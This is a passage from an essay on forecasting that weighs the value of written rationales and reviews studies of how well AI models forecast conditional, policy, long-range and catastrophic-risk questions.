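Some forecasters argue that a lack of written rationales holds their field back. Tournaments reward only the probabilities, and competitors answer dozens of questions at a time, so they have little reason to write down the facts and models behind their estimates. Other people then cannot build on that work or find out why two forecasters disagree. If a forecaster wrote out a model that included, for example, the share of strike votes that lead to strikes, a sceptic could change that number and see how the forecast changes.

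Others reply that rationales take effort and that numerical forecasts with a good track record are often enough on their own. Few people study the physics behind a weather forecast before deciding to take an umbrella. People can also use the numbers alone to see when opinion has shifted and where forecasters disagree, and so where an explanation would be useful. And decision-makers who distrust a forecast may also distrust an AI-written rationale for it.

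The reply is convincing for routine decisions like whether to take an umbrella, but weaker when a reader has to combine several forecasts. Suppose two well-calibrated advisers both raise their forecasts from 10% to 35%. If they rely on the same news report, the best estimate is still 35%. If their evidence is independent, each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 4.8, and the combined probability is about 72%. The advisers give the same forecasts in both cases, so the reader also needs to know what evidence each one used.

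Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives reasons to value both scoring forecasts and reasoning through them. Experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and scored forecasts help to test those justifications. But people also learn by working through a forecast, as when experts and decision-makers plan for different scenarios together. Harford compares handing this work to AI with having it write an essay, where the person misses the thinking that goes into the drafts. Reading a finished rationale would not replace that thinking.

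### Conditional and policy questions

Some of the questions that matter most to decision-makers are also the hardest to score. For example, a conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. A forecast of how likely a weak economy is if the Democrats win an election can't be scored if they lose.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. In Alexander's example, voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already weak, and it may stay weak whoever governs. The probability of a weak economy given a Democratic win would then be high even if the party's policies did no harm. A reader choosing a policy should therefore ask the adviser to compare what would happen under each option, starting from the same conditions.

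Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, the AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's *ForecastBench-Sim* avoids the scoring problem by replaying simulated worlds 1,000 times. In the strategy game Freeciv, 24 models forecast an event, were told one fact about the game's future, and forecast again. When the fact was important, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Their final forecasts had an average squared distance of 0.119 from the true probability. A base rate from other games scored 0.064 without using the new fact, and no model beat it.

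The models' forecasts were already poor without the fact, and adding it changed the average error by only 0.002, so conditional reasoning was probably not the main problem. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning. Still, the results support trusting the direction of a conditional adjustment more than its size.

The models did better at forecasting infections in a simulated epidemic after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models compared beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but that baseline is easy to beat when up to 90% of people are vaccinated. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard epidemic equation that used just the numbers in the prompt. Where such an equation exists, a reader should ask for its result alongside the adviser's forecast.

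*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 real policies whose effects researchers had already measured. On the 26 questions that asked whether something rose, fell or stayed the same, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 72% to 93%. The gain was 27 points when the effect was what most people would expect but only 14 when it was surprising. For example, late pickups increased at day-care centres that fined parents for them, and the models got this right in only 39% of attempts across all prompts. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer hardly helped with surprising effects, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

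The models' training data probably included descriptions of these studies, so He's results show how well the models use published findings, not how well they forecast the effects of new policies. For a new policy, a reader can ask for results from comparable policies, including any that had the opposite effect.

### Long-range forecasts

For decades, the rationale may be the only part of a forecast for 2050 that a reader can evaluate. It may mention the right possibility even if the number doesn't reflect it. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) describe in *Is Capability a Liability?* how Claude Opus 4.6 forecast a price series from Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s. The model wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but then followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A reader who noticed the mention of reform could have asked how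 likely it was and what prices would be if it happened.

Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did worse than weaker ones on long-range forecasts of rapid growth that might suddenly stop, such as epidemics and house-price booms. The problem didn't show up in yes-or-no scores, because a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold gets the same score whether the predicted quantity is slightly too high or a million times too high. A good record on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't show that an adviser's numerical ranges are reliable.

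The link with capability may not be general, since the more capable models did better at every time horizon in *ForecastBench-Sim*'s later Freeciv test. The error also isn't always in the same direction, so readers can't fix such forecasts by moving them all up or all down. On historical measles outbreaks, the models' forecasts were often too low. At 20 weeks, actual cases exceeded their 75th percentile 82% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

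Catastrophes that have never happened are even harder to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the AIRO dashboard's forecasts from September 2026, in which the median of four models was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and human experts had given 2% on a similar question. Such an event has no obvious reference class. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful.

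Abaluck proposes testing the forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as smaller security incidents and benchmark results. Each question would specify the condition, the outcome, the deadline, the place and the role AI must have played, as precisely as a prediction-market contract. These tests could expose a bad forecaster, but success on common events would not show that a system can tell a 0.5% risk from a 5% one.

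*ForecastBench-Sim* gives some reason to doubt AI forecasts. In a city simulator, the models it tested gave average probabilities of 5–30% to events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. Some overestimation was inevitable because the researchers had selected events they knew to be rare, but 8 of the 24 models also failed to beat a simple base rate.

Rationales may still help a reader find out why one model gives 1.5% and another 7.5%. If the models disagree about how fast AI will improve or how well safeguards will work, the reader can ask both to forecast related questions that will resolve within a year.
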